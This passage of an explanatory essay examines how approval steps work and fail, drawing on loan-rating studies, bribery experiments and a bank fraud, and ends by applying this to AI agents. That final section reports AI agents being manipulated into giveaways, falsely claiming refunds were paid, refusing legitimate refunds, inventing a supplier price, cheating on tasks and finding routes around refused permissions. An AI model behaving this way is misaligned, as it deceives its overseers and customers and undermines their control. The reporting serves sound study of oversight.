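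The reform kept the approval step, in which a committee chaired by the branch president voted on each loan, but changed what the requester stood to lose. Officers also stood to gain when their loans were repaid. Among 299 officers, those whose repayment record was one standard deviation better were about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted.

Ratings ran from 1 to 8, as in Switzerland. Before the reform they barely predicted repayment. Firms repaid 57.7% of their loans in full and on time at a rating of 3, 46.7% at 6 and 61.7% at 8. Afterwards the share rose with each step up in rating, from 72.8% at 3 to 100% at 8. Qian and colleagues compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from after it, controlling for differences in the borrowers' finances. Each extra rating point went with a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of full repayment after the reform, and no higher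 chance before it.

Before the reform, firms that had defaulted in the past year tended to get better ratings than similar firms that hadn't, but afterwards they got worse ones. The average rating fell from 5.47 to 5.29 even though borrowers had become more profitable and less indebted, which suggests officers had stopped inflating the ratings. The bank also gave the ratings more weight in setting interest rates.

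China's economy was also booming, and the share of loans repaid in full and on time rose from 54% to 87%. Qian and colleagues had data from only one bank, so they had no unreformed bank to compare it with. Their results did hold up when they allowed for the number of competing lenders nearby.

Loan officers who sign their ratings can still be pressured. Qian and colleagues describe a struggling textile company whose executives lobbied government officials, some of whom then tried to persuade senior staff at the bank's local branch. The loan officers gave the company a favourable rating, perhaps because of this pressure. The rating helped win approval from a higher branch, and the company defaulted. In another case, officers raised the rating of a copper company with a poor recent record because they had learned of confidential talks about a rescue, and the company repaid on time. A distant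 approver would have seen little difference between the two ratings.

The Swiss and Chinese loan officers differed mainly in their incentives. The Swiss officers benefited from lending more and left it to someone else to object. The Chinese officers also had an approver, but their names were on the ratings and their careers depended partly on whether the borrowers repaid.

### Approvers who know the requester

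Long acquaintance can make an approver lenient, as it seems to have done at Allfirst, where the treasurer and the trader went to the same church. Qian and colleagues found that it can also improve a check. For 2,597 loans made after the reform, they measured how long the loan officer and the branch president had worked at the same branch, which averaged 1.7 years.

The longer the officer and the president had worked together, the more weight the bank gave the officer's rating. A rating four notches higher lowered the interest rate by 0.34 standard deviations for a pair with an average overlap and by 0.52 for a pair with 3.1 years together. The extra weight was justified, because each additional year together added about 0.9 percentage points to the increase in the chance of full repayment that came with a one-notch higher rating. Neither the officer's experience nor the president's had the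 same effect.

One explanation is that the approver learns each requester's habits. A manager who has worked with two cashiers for three years may know that one calls every customer "genuine" and the other rarely does. In the $20 deduction example, a manager who knew that the new employee never padded requests would deduct nothing, and the honest request would succeed.

However, nobody assigned officers to presidents at random, and a president may keep the good officers and move the bad ones elsewhere. Qian and colleagues controlled for each officer's past loan performance, which made little difference, but they accept that this does not rule out such selection. When they excluded state-owned borrowers, the effect on repayment shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

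The paper also points out that pairs who know each other well may be more likely to collude in favour of a doubtful borrower. Its data on pairs come only from the period when officers already had good reason to be accurate. If a cashier wants refunds for friends, three years of friendship with the manager could easily have the opposite effect.

Rotating staff also has benefits. Qian and colleagues cite research on an Argentine bank that rotated its loan officers. Officers who expected to hand over their clients gave ratings that predicted default better, because they had a stronger reason to report bad news. A business could get the benefits of both familiarity and rotation by keeping the approver in place and moving requesters between customers. The approver would still get to know the requesters, and a different requester would eventually see each customer's file.

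### What an approval step cost in Punjab

Approval can also be expensive when nobody games it. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, in an experiment on 600 procurement officers, who buy goods for public offices, in 26 districts. The researchers shifted authority from the monitors who oversee purchases to some of the officers, and separately offered some officers financial incentives.

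Greater autonomy alone cut the prices that officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The saving was larger where monitors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Financial incentives had little effect except where monitors did not cause delays, because an officer waiting for someone else's approval has few ways to earn a bonus by buying well.

The 9% is a net figure, so it already includes any losses from officers who used their new freedom to accept inflated prices from friendly suppliers. It does not include money spent on things nobody needed, since a bribed officer can buy useless goods at a good price. The experiment also reduced the monitors' authority but did not remove it, so it does not show what would happen with no oversight at all.

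Because the researchers changed the rules themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Swiss or Chinese data. But the setting is less like a shop, so the 9% figure can't be used to estimate the cost of a manager override. It does show that the approver's wages may be a small part of the total cost. In the earlier example, searching the sales records for 1,000 refunds took $500 of a manager's time. If the wait drives away 1% of those customers, and each would have brought in $100 of future profit, the shop loses another $1,000.

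The delay may also change what staff ask for. A cashier who knows that an override takes ten minutes may talk an honest customer out of a refund, or split a $60 refund into two of $30 to stay below the limit. Either way, managers have fewer requests to examine, and the control will seem from the log to be working smoothly.

### When requesters learn to game an approver

Requesters need repeated attempts to learn how to game an approver. Suppose a manager approves 95% of refunds that staff label "faulty" and 60% of those they label "changed mind". A cashier who tries each label once has a 57% chance of getting both refunds approved, and then learns nothing about which label works better. After 20 of each, the cashier can expect 19 approvals for "faulty" and 12 for "changed mind", and knows which to use. A customer who returns one item a year won't learn this unless someone with more experience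 tells them.

Requesters also need feedback to adapt, and every decision gives them some. A manager who says "I could have approved that if it were faulty" reveals much more than one who asks to see the kettle. Checking the same item every time is also informative, as the Swiss loan officers had evidently noticed. A manager could instead pick at random which part of a request to verify, so that requesters can't safely exaggerate any part of it. Giving no reasons would be a mistake, because honest staff need to know what they got wrong.

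Finally, the requester needs a stake in the outcome. A cashier on a fixed wage gains little from a larger refund except getting rid of an angry customer, but a cashier whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores gains from every approval. If the approver has the same stake, the two may collude, and the requester no longer needs to disguise requests.

Employers can change what staff stand to gain or lose more easily than they can stop them from learning. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment in which bank loan officers screened borrowers more carefully, and took less credit risk, when their pay depended on the quality of their loans as well as the number. The Chinese officers also rated many borrowers and could see which ones repaid. This practice and feedback, which can teach others to exaggerate, taught them to be accurate because they had something to lose if they were wrong.

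## Laboratory tests of whether two people cheat less than one

Because collusion between a requester and an approver leaves little trace, economists have recreated it in laboratories, where they can pay people real money for cheating together and change one rule at a time. *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) introduced a game in which one player can pay another for a favour that harms people outside the deal, and many of these economists use versions of it. If a second approval prevents corruption, the favour should be granted less often when two people have to approve it.

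### How the bribery game works

In the version that Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, used, a briber and an official each start a round with 12 points, worth five euro cents apiece. The round has up to three steps:

1. The briber offers the official between 0 and 12 points. The experimenter triples the offer, on the assumption that money matters more to a poorly paid official than to a rich firm.
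2. The official accepts or rejects. An official who accepts keeps the tripled amount. One who rejects keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to outsiders.
3. An official who has accepted decides whether to do the favour. Doing it costs the official 4 points, gives the briber 16 and costs outsiders 24. If the official does nothing, outsiders lose 4.

With a bribe of 5 points, the round can end in three ways:

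| What the official does | Briber ends with | Official ends with | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the bribe | 7 | 17 | +10 |
| Keeps the bribe, does nothing | 7 | 27 | −4 |
| Keeps the bribe, does the favour | 23 | 23 | −24 |

In six of the eight sessions, the outsiders were four other players picked at random. In the other two, the players' choices instead raised or lowered a donation to Doctors Without Borders, and they behaved much the same.

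A selfish official who has received a bribe does best to keep it and do nothing, so a briber who foresaw this would never pay. But players stay with the same partners for ten rounds, and an official who does the favour can hope for another bribe in the next round. The deal therefore depends on trust, since neither side can take the other to court. Concern for outsiders does little to stop bribery. When Abbink and colleagues removed the harm to outsiders from their game, the amount of bribery did not appear to change.

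### Two officials with a veto

Schikora ran the game with 192 people at the University of Munich. Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and both chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange written messages. If that failed too, the honest option took effect, so either official could block the deal.

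| Version | Rounds in which the corrupt deal went through | Average bribe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One official, same briber every round | 25% | 3.18 |
| One official, two bribers in turn | 25% | 3.16 |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.58 |
| Two officials splitting the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.15 |

If two officials had each independently agreed 25% of the time, both would have agreed in only about 6% of rounds. Instead, deals went through 47% of the time, compared with 25% for one official. Paying both officials in full gave each the same incentive as an official working alone, so the increase comes from deciding together. Splitting the bribe is closer to real life, and it reduced corruption only slightly, partly because bribers offered more to make up for the split.

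The rise came from officials who gave up their veto. When both received the full bribe, they disagreed at first about doing the favour in 51 of 160 rounds, and the reluctant official then agreed in 37 of those. When they split the bribe, the reluctant official agreed in 49 of 93 disagreements. If every reluctant official had kept refusing, the deal would have gone through in 24% of rounds in one version and 22% in the other, about as often as with a single official.

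The messages suggest why reluctant officials changed their minds. Schikora sorted the messages of 22 pairs into 132 statements. In about 56% of these, officials argued for whatever would bring in the most money over the remaining rounds, usually by keeping the briber happy. They mentioned the harm to outsiders in only 12%, and some statements did both. When an official raised the harm, the conversation usually went on to an argument about money, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. Only pairs who still disagreed after seeing each other's choices could write messages, so they may not be typical, but a second approval is meant for cases like theirs, in which one person has doubts.

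Pairs also bargained harder than lone officials. They delivered the favour more often when the bribe was above 5 points and tended to withhold it when the bribe was very small. Eleven of the 132 statements were arguments for refusing a favour so that the briber would pay more next time. Someone auditing only the decisions would see occasional refusals and might conclude that the check was working.

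### Experiments in which two did better

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups offered and accepted more bribes than individuals, in both Germany and China. Only German women were less corrupt in a group than alone. The data cover 504 university students and are public as *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015).

Other experiments suggest that two people sometimes cheat less than one. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) required two people on the briber's side to agree before any money went to the official. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The test resembles a company that requires two signatures on outgoing payments more than a shop with a manager override.

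Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring two people to decide significantly reduced corruption, which they attribute to greater uncertainty. When they added a go-between who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept, the benefit disappeared completely. A cashier would play the same role by telling a dishonest customer when to find a manager who approves refunds without question.

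Schikora's officials could see each other's choices and talk, which could give them the information that the go-between supplied. The players in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment could not communicate, according to Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018). This difference may explain why the experiments disagree. Horten, a master's student at the University of Passau, noticed the pattern and tested it on 177 people, most of them students, whom she paid in snacks.

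In each of five rounds, a firm could offer a bribe to two officials. If both accepted, the firm's notional payoff rose from €6 to €12 and each official's from €2 to €4. Horten represented the harm to society by tearing up a blank sheet of paper. In one half of the comparison, the officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
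| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Cases in which the two officials made the same choice | 50% | 79% |

Without the chat, both officials accepted 25% of the time, exactly the rate expected if each had decided independently with a 50% chance of accepting (0.5 × 0.5). With the chat, independent choices would have led both to accept about 27% of the time, but they did so 41% of the time. Talking helped pairs to accept together or refuse together, but did not make people more willing to take a bribe. The firms offered fewer bribes when officials could talk, which Horten had not expected.

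This is a seminar paper with trivial stakes and no version with one official, and it treats repeated decisions by the same people as independent. Still, it is the only one of these experiments that varied communication while keeping the number of deciders fixed. If a lone official would also have accepted half the time, adding a second official would have halved the number of corrupt deals when the two could not talk, but cut it by less than a fifth when they could.

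Colluders also need to know whether they can trust each other. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, start from a bank cashier who needs a second employee to approve a fraudulent payment. The cashier has to find a colleague who is dishonest enough to help but won't take all the money. In their experiment, fixed groups of six played 30 rounds in which partners could cheat the experimenter together and also cheat each other. Partners cooperated well when everyone could see the whole group's past behavior, but tended to betray one another when they knew less. People who had cheated more when playing alone were also less trustworthy accomplices.

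Assigning approvers at random might therefore hinder collusion in large shops and banks, and it also stops staff from seeking out the quickest approver. Random assignment works less well in a small shop, where staff soon learn what their colleagues are like.

### Paying someone to watch a die

Both officials in the bribery game profit from the deal, but managers usually don't profit from the refunds they approve, so an experiment with an independently paid observer is closer to the managers' position. *Dealing with Opportunism* (Beck, 2021), a doctoral thesis, includes such an experiment, which Beck ran with three colleagues on 396 people, most of them students at the University of Kassel.

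Each player rolled a die in private and reported the number. Reports of 1 to 5 paid that many euros, and a 6 paid nothing. Honest players would earn €2.50 on average. A higher group average suggests that some players lied, though nobody could prove that a particular player had.

| Who reported the roll | Reports | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 39 | €3.67 |
| Two people together, each receiving the payout | 36 | €4.14 |
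| One person, with a monitor watching | 86 | €3.78 |
| One person, after signing an honesty oath | 29 | €2.66 |
| One person, setting the payout of someone who set theirs | 35 | €3.17 |
| One person, setting a stranger's payout with no such exchange | 49 | €2.69 |

The pairs' payout was higher than for people acting alone, but the gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.19). The result is evidence that a partner does not make people more honest, but weaker evidence that a partner makes them less honest. In an earlier trial, Beck and his colleagues also asked the pairs how well they knew each other. Those who knew each other better reported higher numbers, with a correlation of 0.64.

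Beck paid the monitors €0, €1, €3 or €5 regardless of what the player reported, so they had no financial reason to lie. Their job was to watch the roll and confirm the result, and 84 of the 86 monitors confirmed their player's report. But 34 of the 86 players reported a 5, the highest-paying number, when a fair die would produce about 14. Perhaps 20 of those reports were false, and nearly all of the monitors who saw them must have confirmed them. Paying the monitors more made no difference, which is not surprising because nobody paid them for catching a lie or fined them for missing one.

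The players who signed a promise not to lie for their own gain reported rolls that averaged close to what honest reporting would produce. But only 29 players signed, and they reported their rolls minutes later, while a cashier who signed a code of conduct three years ago may not give it much thought.

### What checking costs the checker

A monitor who exposes a lie has to confront the liar. Karg and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Cheating in Hierarchical Teams*, measured how people feel about a superior who checks on them. They recruited Americans online, 308 for one study and 416 for another, and told each participant that they would work under a leader. The leader was really a computer program.

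In the first study, participants rolled an on-screen die 20 times and reported each result to the leader, who could accept or check it. If the leader accepted, both received the reported number of points. If the leader checked, the leader received half the points, and the participant received half for an honest report and nothing for a false one. The leader therefore always earned more by not checking. For half of the participants, the leader checked 90% of reports in the first ten rounds and 10% in the last ten. For the rest, the order was reversed. In both cases the leader accepted reports of 1 and 2.

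A check in one round halved the odds that the participant would cheat in the next. But soon after the leader stopped checking, cheating rose to about the level seen among people whose leader had hardly checked from the start.

Participants rated a leader who checked less as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and felt closer to that leader. After the game, they could entrust some of their earnings to the leader, who might or might not return a share. They entrusted more to a leader who had stopped checking than to one who had started.

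Participants disliked checks partly because a check cost an honest participant half of that round's earnings. An honest cashier also loses something when a manager spends five minutes examining a refund, but not half an hour's pay. The first study may therefore exaggerate how much honest staff resent being checked.

The second study helps to separate the effect of losing money from the effect of losing an accomplice. The leader now checked 25% of reports of 4 or more. For some participants, a successful lie also paid the leader, while for others it cost the leader all of that round's points. When participants could lie, they did so in 42% of rounds if the leader stood to gain and 27% if the leader stood to lose. Checks again lowered ratings of trustworthiness, competence and closeness, although the fall in moral ratings was too small to rule out chance. Participants caught lying resented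 it more if the lie would have paid the leader too. They seem to have treated the check as a breach of a tacit agreement, even though they had never spoken to the leader.

This means a manager at a till can gain some goodwill from the cashier by approving quickly and lose some by checking carefully. The participants were strangers playing for a few cents a round, and the researchers measured only what subordinates thought of leaders, not whether real leaders check less to stay popular. But Beck's monitors sat beside the person they were supposed to expose and had nothing to gain from exposing them.

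### Shared blame, justification and split gains

Beck explains the lying with a model in which people who witness a lie share the blame for it. A player enjoys money, with each extra euro worth a little less than the last, but pays a moral cost for every euro gained by lying. If *n* people share the blame and the cost per euro is *c*, the player weighs

√(payout) − *c* × (size of the lie)/*n*

An extra euro of lying stops being worth it when 1/(2√*T*) = *c*/*n*, where *T* is the payout the player would most like to report. This gives

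*T* = (*n*/2*c*)²

Suppose *c* is 0.5. A player alone has a target of €1 and will not lie to get more. With a second person to share the blame, the target rises to €4. Being watched may make lying feel worse, which raises *c*, but *c* would have to double to bring the target back to €1. Beck estimates from the payouts that a monitor raised *c* by at least 70%. In this example, a 70% rise gives a target of about €1.38, still higher than for a player alone.

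The model explains how a monitor could make a player feel more guilty and still fail to reduce lying. But Beck derived the 70% from the same payouts the model is meant to explain, so that figure isn't independent support for the model. The model also predicts more lying with a monitor than without one, but payouts were nearly identical with and without one. Sharing the blame between more people can't explain Horten's result either, because every bribe there needed two officials whether or not they could talk.

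Another explanation is that partners persuade each other to accept bribes by supplying excuses. The 37 rounds in which one of Schikora's reluctant officials changed their mind fit this idea, but Horten's officials were no more willing to accept after chatting than when they could not chat. Schikora's pairs could receive up to nine more bribes from the same person, while Horten's players joined a new group every round. Most of the arguments Schikora recorded were about future income, so the reluctant officials may have accepted because refusing would have lost them money.

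In the dice experiments, people who could only raise a stranger's payout hardly lied, and in Schikora's experiment splitting the bribe reduced corruption a little (from 47% to 42%, *p* = 0.08). These results count against the idea that sharing the gains makes cheating easier to excuse because a lie that helps a partner can feel generous. People seem to start a lie only when they gain from it themselves, but Beck's monitors show that a second person may go along with it without gaining anything.

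The most consistent finding is that two people cheat more easily when each knows that the other will go along. Cheating together became easier in experiments that gave people this knowledge through a chat (Horten), a go-between (Fan and colleagues) or public records (Andrighetto and colleagues). These experiments used different games in different countries, so a direct test in one laboratory could still overturn the pattern.

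### How far a refund desk resembles the game

A refund that a cashier and a manager both know to be false shares the main features of the game, since two people must agree, either can refuse, and an absent owner bears the cost. In sweethearting, the friend at the counter is in the briber's position and may repay the cashier with a favour later. The staff may also work together for years, far longer than the game's ten rounds.

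In the bribery game, both officials know exactly what they are agreeing to. Most bad refund requests instead deceive the approver, as when a manager approves a refund for a box with a brick in it. These experiments don't measure how often that happens, because they cover only approvers who know about the cheating or prefer not to know.

The penalties are also unrealistic. In Horten's game, each corrupt deal carried a 0.3% chance that all three players would lose everything they had earned. In Schikora's, a fixed cost of 4 points represented the risk of punishment. A manager caught sharing in false refunds loses their job and may face prosecution. A second approval is also meant to deter, so games with such weak penalties leave out much of its possible benefit. On the other hand, a bribe of 5 points was worth 25 cents, and a manager could be offered much more.

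The instructions in Schikora's game also used neutral language, describing transfers between "type A" and "type B". This may make corruption feel like a puzzle, although Schikora cites earlier research in which openly describing the game as bribery made no significant difference. Students may also be more likely than shop managers to think it acceptable to take an experimenter's money.

The 47% and the 84 out of 86 are therefore no guide to how often real managers collude. Comparisons between versions of the same game are more useful because both versions share the same unrealistic features. They suggest that an employer gains little from adding a second approver who sits next to the first, talks to them all day and has the same reasons to approve.

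A shop could test whether familiarity between clerks and managers leads to more false refunds. It could randomly assign half of its override requests to the manager on duty and half to a manager at another branch who sees the goods on camera, then audit a sample from each half. If the distant manager approved fewer false refunds, familiarity would be a plausible reason. But the distant manager would also be less able to inspect the goods, so the shop would need to count the deceptions each manager missed separately from collusion.

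### Punjab National Bank

Collusion that gets round a second approval can be very expensive. In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, announced that it had found about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions at one branch in Mumbai. The transactions involved letters of undertaking, in which a bank promises to repay another bank's loan if its customer does not. The customers were companies linked to the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi.

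In its complaint to India's Central Bureau of Investigation, Punjab National Bank accused a deputy manager and a more junior employee of issuing the letters without authority and sending them through SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions, without entering them in the bank's own ledger. The bank's head office therefore saw no new debt, even though overseas lenders saw a valid promise from the bank.

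SWIFT messages normally pass through a maker and a checker, so the messages looked properly approved. An accusation against two employees does not establish who entered each message and who approved it, or whether one person used both logins. The system would have accepted the messages whether two employees colluded, like Schikora's officials, or one person used both logins, like the cashier who knows the manager's code.

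The scheme came to light after the deputy manager retired. In January 2018 the companies asked the branch for new letters, and the new staff wanted the full amount in cash as security. The companies objected that they had never had to provide it before. Like the third Citigroup employee who noticed the $81 trillion, the new staff had no part in the earlier entries. A routine comparison of the SWIFT log with the ledger could have exposed the letters years earlier, no matter who had approved them. India's central bank later told banks to link the two systems.

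## What changes when an AI agent asks for the refund

Cashiers, traders and loan officers who needed someone's approval had wages, friends and jobs to lose. An AI agent has none of these, so it lacks some of their reasons for making a bad request, such as favoring a friend, but it also lacks the fear of losing a job that might stop them. The approver may be a person or a second agent. When a person approves an agent's proposed action before it takes effect, businesses call this a sign-off. Anthropic has tried using a second agent as the approver in a real shop.

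### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to trick it. Anthropic reported that in the first phase they talked the agent into handing out discount codes and giving away items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

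Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. In one message, the CEO told the shopkeeper that "all financial decisions require CEO approval". When a customer wanted special treatment, the shopkeeper now had to ask the CEO, much as a cashier asks a manager.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. The CEO turned down more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, which implies an approval rate of about 89%. Over the same period, refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

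An approval rate of 89% could be right if most requests deserved approval. The switch from discounts to refunds is more worrying, because a refund gives up the whole price. Suppose a shop used to give 50 discounts of $3 and five refunds of $15 a week, which cost it $225. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it gives ten discounts and 15 refunds, which cost $255. Anthropic published no dollar totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the total cost of its concessions rose or fell.

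The shop did start making money, with steady weekly profits from October 2025, according to the reading of Anthropic's chart in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. But Anthropic had also switched to newer models, improved the instructions and let the shopkeeper see what it had paid for each item, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic suspects that the profits came in spite of the CEO. It gives more credit to a rule that made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which brought in facts that neither agent would otherwise have used.

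Anthropic attributes the CEO's poor performance to both agents running on the same underlying model, which gave them many of the same blind spots. One employee asked to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and the CEO called the idea "Brilliant!" Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. This error falls within *s* in the earlier formula for shared errors, the share that no checker with the same knowledge can see.

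This evidence comes from one small shop whose customers were trying to break it, and Anthropic had no comparison shop without a CEO agent. It is better evidence about using one agent to check another than about human sign-off.

### Customers now put pressure on the agent

A person who approves refunds at a screen doesn't face a shouting customer or a queue, so they should feel less pressure. This is an inference, but it fits Glikson and colleagues' finding that service workers no longer paid angry customers more after hearing that customers could not harm them.

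The customer can still put pressure on the agent, and with much less embarrassment than in a shop, because they can try the same story 20 times in a chat window without anyone staring at them. When Anthropic lent its setups from both phases to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

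In another trial, reported by Fortune (2026), about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to break an Andon Labs agent. It refused requests for firearms, edible insects and marijuana, so one editor used Claude to produce a fake letter on hotel letterhead. An agent can refuse a request for a firearm based on the request alone, but somebody has to contact the hotel to catch a forged letter. Because software can write a convincing letter in seconds, documents supplied by customers are weaker evidence for both agents and people.

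Recent models can also be too strict. Andon Labs runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. The instructions, published in *Vending-Bench 2*, tell the model that only its bank balance counts. Unhappy customers can write in at any time to demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refuses refunds and that xAI's Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. Some earlier Claude models falsely told customers that refunds had been paid.

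The office agent gave too much away, while the simulated agents gave too little. Their instructions probably account for much of the difference, though the models and customers also differed. Approving refunds can catch only the cases where an agent gives too much, because an honest customer whom the agent refuses never appears in the approver's queue. A business that wants to find wrongful refusals has to check a sample of refused claims.

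### No friends, but plenty of strangers

Sweethearting, in which a cashier gives free goods to a few people they know, should almost disappear when the maker is an agent, because an agent has no friends at the counter and nobody can repay it with a favour later. Anthropic instead saw a more general leniency when its models ran a shop, and suspects that training them to be helpful made them run it like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A lenient agent may give free goods to anyone who asks.

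An agent also knows less about who it is dealing with. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed, with no evidence, that their entire part of the company had voted for it, then proposed "Big Mihir". The shopkeeper announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and the project's staff had to restore Seymour Cash. A customer who can persuade an agent that the boss has changed might also persuade it that the boss has approved a refund. A business can prevent this by accepting approvals only through a separate login, so that nothing a customer types counts as approval.

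Reviewers may also find it easier to refuse an agent's request. Karg and colleagues' participants thought less of a leader who checked their work, but a reviewer who rejects an agent's request upsets nobody on the team. A manager whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores still has a reason to approve the refund, as does a reviewer who is friends with the customer.

### Reviewers get used to agents

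The problem of volume almost certainly gets worse. Ten cashiers can make only a limited number of refund requests an hour, while an agent can talk to hundreds of customers at once, including overnight.

The longest record of how reviewers' behavior changes comes from software projects, where people review proposed code before a project accepts it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for the agents' changes rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their approval rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code.

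The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned that the agents' work was usually sound, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. The study compares approvals and comments but doesn't measure how many bad changes got through. Anthropic's test, in which testers refused fewer planted dangerous commands late in a session, is better evidence on that point. But approvals of human work fell, so the reviewers probably hadn't just become more lenient about everything.

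Developers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that time pressure, fatigue and too much information had made them stop reading what agents asked them to approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In its model, a harmful request is more likely to get past the reviewer when a system asks for approval hundreds of times than when it asks five times. The paper did not observe real reviewers.

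An agent might also adapt to the reviewer's fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer shows more signs of tiredness. This is only a proposed measurement. It would matter most to firms that tune their agents to get more requests approved, because a tired reviewer's approvals would then help shape the agent's style.

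### The agent's summary and the order record

A manager at a till can inspect the returned item, but someone approving an AI agent's refund request often has only the agent's account of what the customer said. A customer's lie can therefore reach the approver even when the agent reports it accurately. If the approver sees only a summary, they rely more on information from the maker, in this case the agent.

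A customer's records can reverse a first impression. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, a 2026 set of test cases for AI agents, includes a customer who wants a refund on a $152.27 order because the wrong product arrived. She has 30 earlier orders and 15 returns, a 50% rate that looks like fraud. But her order history shows that every return was an exchange for a different size and that she has brought the shop $5,879.84 in net revenue, so the right decision is to approve the refund. A reviewer who read only "50% return rate, possible fraud" would probably refuse it.

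Reviewers approve fewer unsafe actions when they can see what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens that gave participants different amounts of information about an agent's earlier actions. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing a plain log of those actions. Turning the log into a statement of what the requested action would lead to reduced unsafe approvals further and made decisions faster, though the size of that extra gain was very uncertain. Participants who saw the statement also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw the plain log. A confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and the paper recommends testing that next.

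Whether an agent's own account is honest seems to depend on the model. *Truthgate* (2026) gave coding agents impossible tasks to see whether they would cheat. In all 46 cheating cases examined for disclosure, the agent disclosed what it had done in its report. In a larger set, an AI judge that read only the final reports caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged five of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules caught only 27 of the cheats. Reading the maker's account was enough to catch the cheating there. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a newer Claude model had described its solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code, though peralice calls the post's results very tentative.

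Online sales give the approver an advantage over a manager with an unlabelled kettle, because the order, payment and delivery scan are already recorded. Ordinary software can show these records to the approver without passing them through the agent, so the approver could rely less on the maker's account. A photograph the customer uploads doesn't help in the same way, because the customer controls it.

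### Finding another route after a refusal

Loan officers in the Swiss banks moved their exaggeration to the part of the form that nobody corrected. They could try repeatedly, they got feedback, and they had a stake in the outcome. An agent that starts each conversation afresh doesn't remember earlier refusals, and the shopkeeper's return to discount codes suggests that even an agent with notes may not learn much. Agents should therefore game the approval process less where the firm gives them no memory of decisions and no reward for approvals. This is an inference, and it won't hold if engineers keep rewriting the agent's instructions until more of its requests are approved.

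Within a single task, though, agents do look for ways around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If a $60 refund were refused, a refund agent might propose two $30 refunds, or $60 of store credit, much as Coles Myer's thieves turned to vouchers. A limit on the total value of concessions per customer, whatever form they take, would prevent this.

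An agent can also invent the facts that support its request. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and not been given. The competitor matched the false quote. Andon Labs counts a statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The example shows that an agent pursuing a target can invent evidence, and an agent with a target for satisfied customers might do so in its refund requests. It doesn't show that a refund agent would lie to its approver, because this agent was negotiating with suppliers to increase its own profit.

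Customers can probably game the system more easily when an AI agent requests the refund. Professional fraudsters at Coles Myer had to find a store whose manager would give in. If one agent serves every branch, a story that works once will probably work everywhere, and fraudsters can share it online. If somebody notices, though, the firm can correct every branch at once.

### Who could collude with an agent

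A cashier and a manager can split the money from a false refund, but a reviewer has nothing to offer an agent, so collusion between requester and approver should become less common. But a dishonest reviewer may not need a partner on the staff. A friend could tell the agent a plausible story, and the reviewer could approve the resulting request. If the system assigns requests at random between two reviewers, about half of the friend's claims will go to the other reviewer, who may believe the same story.

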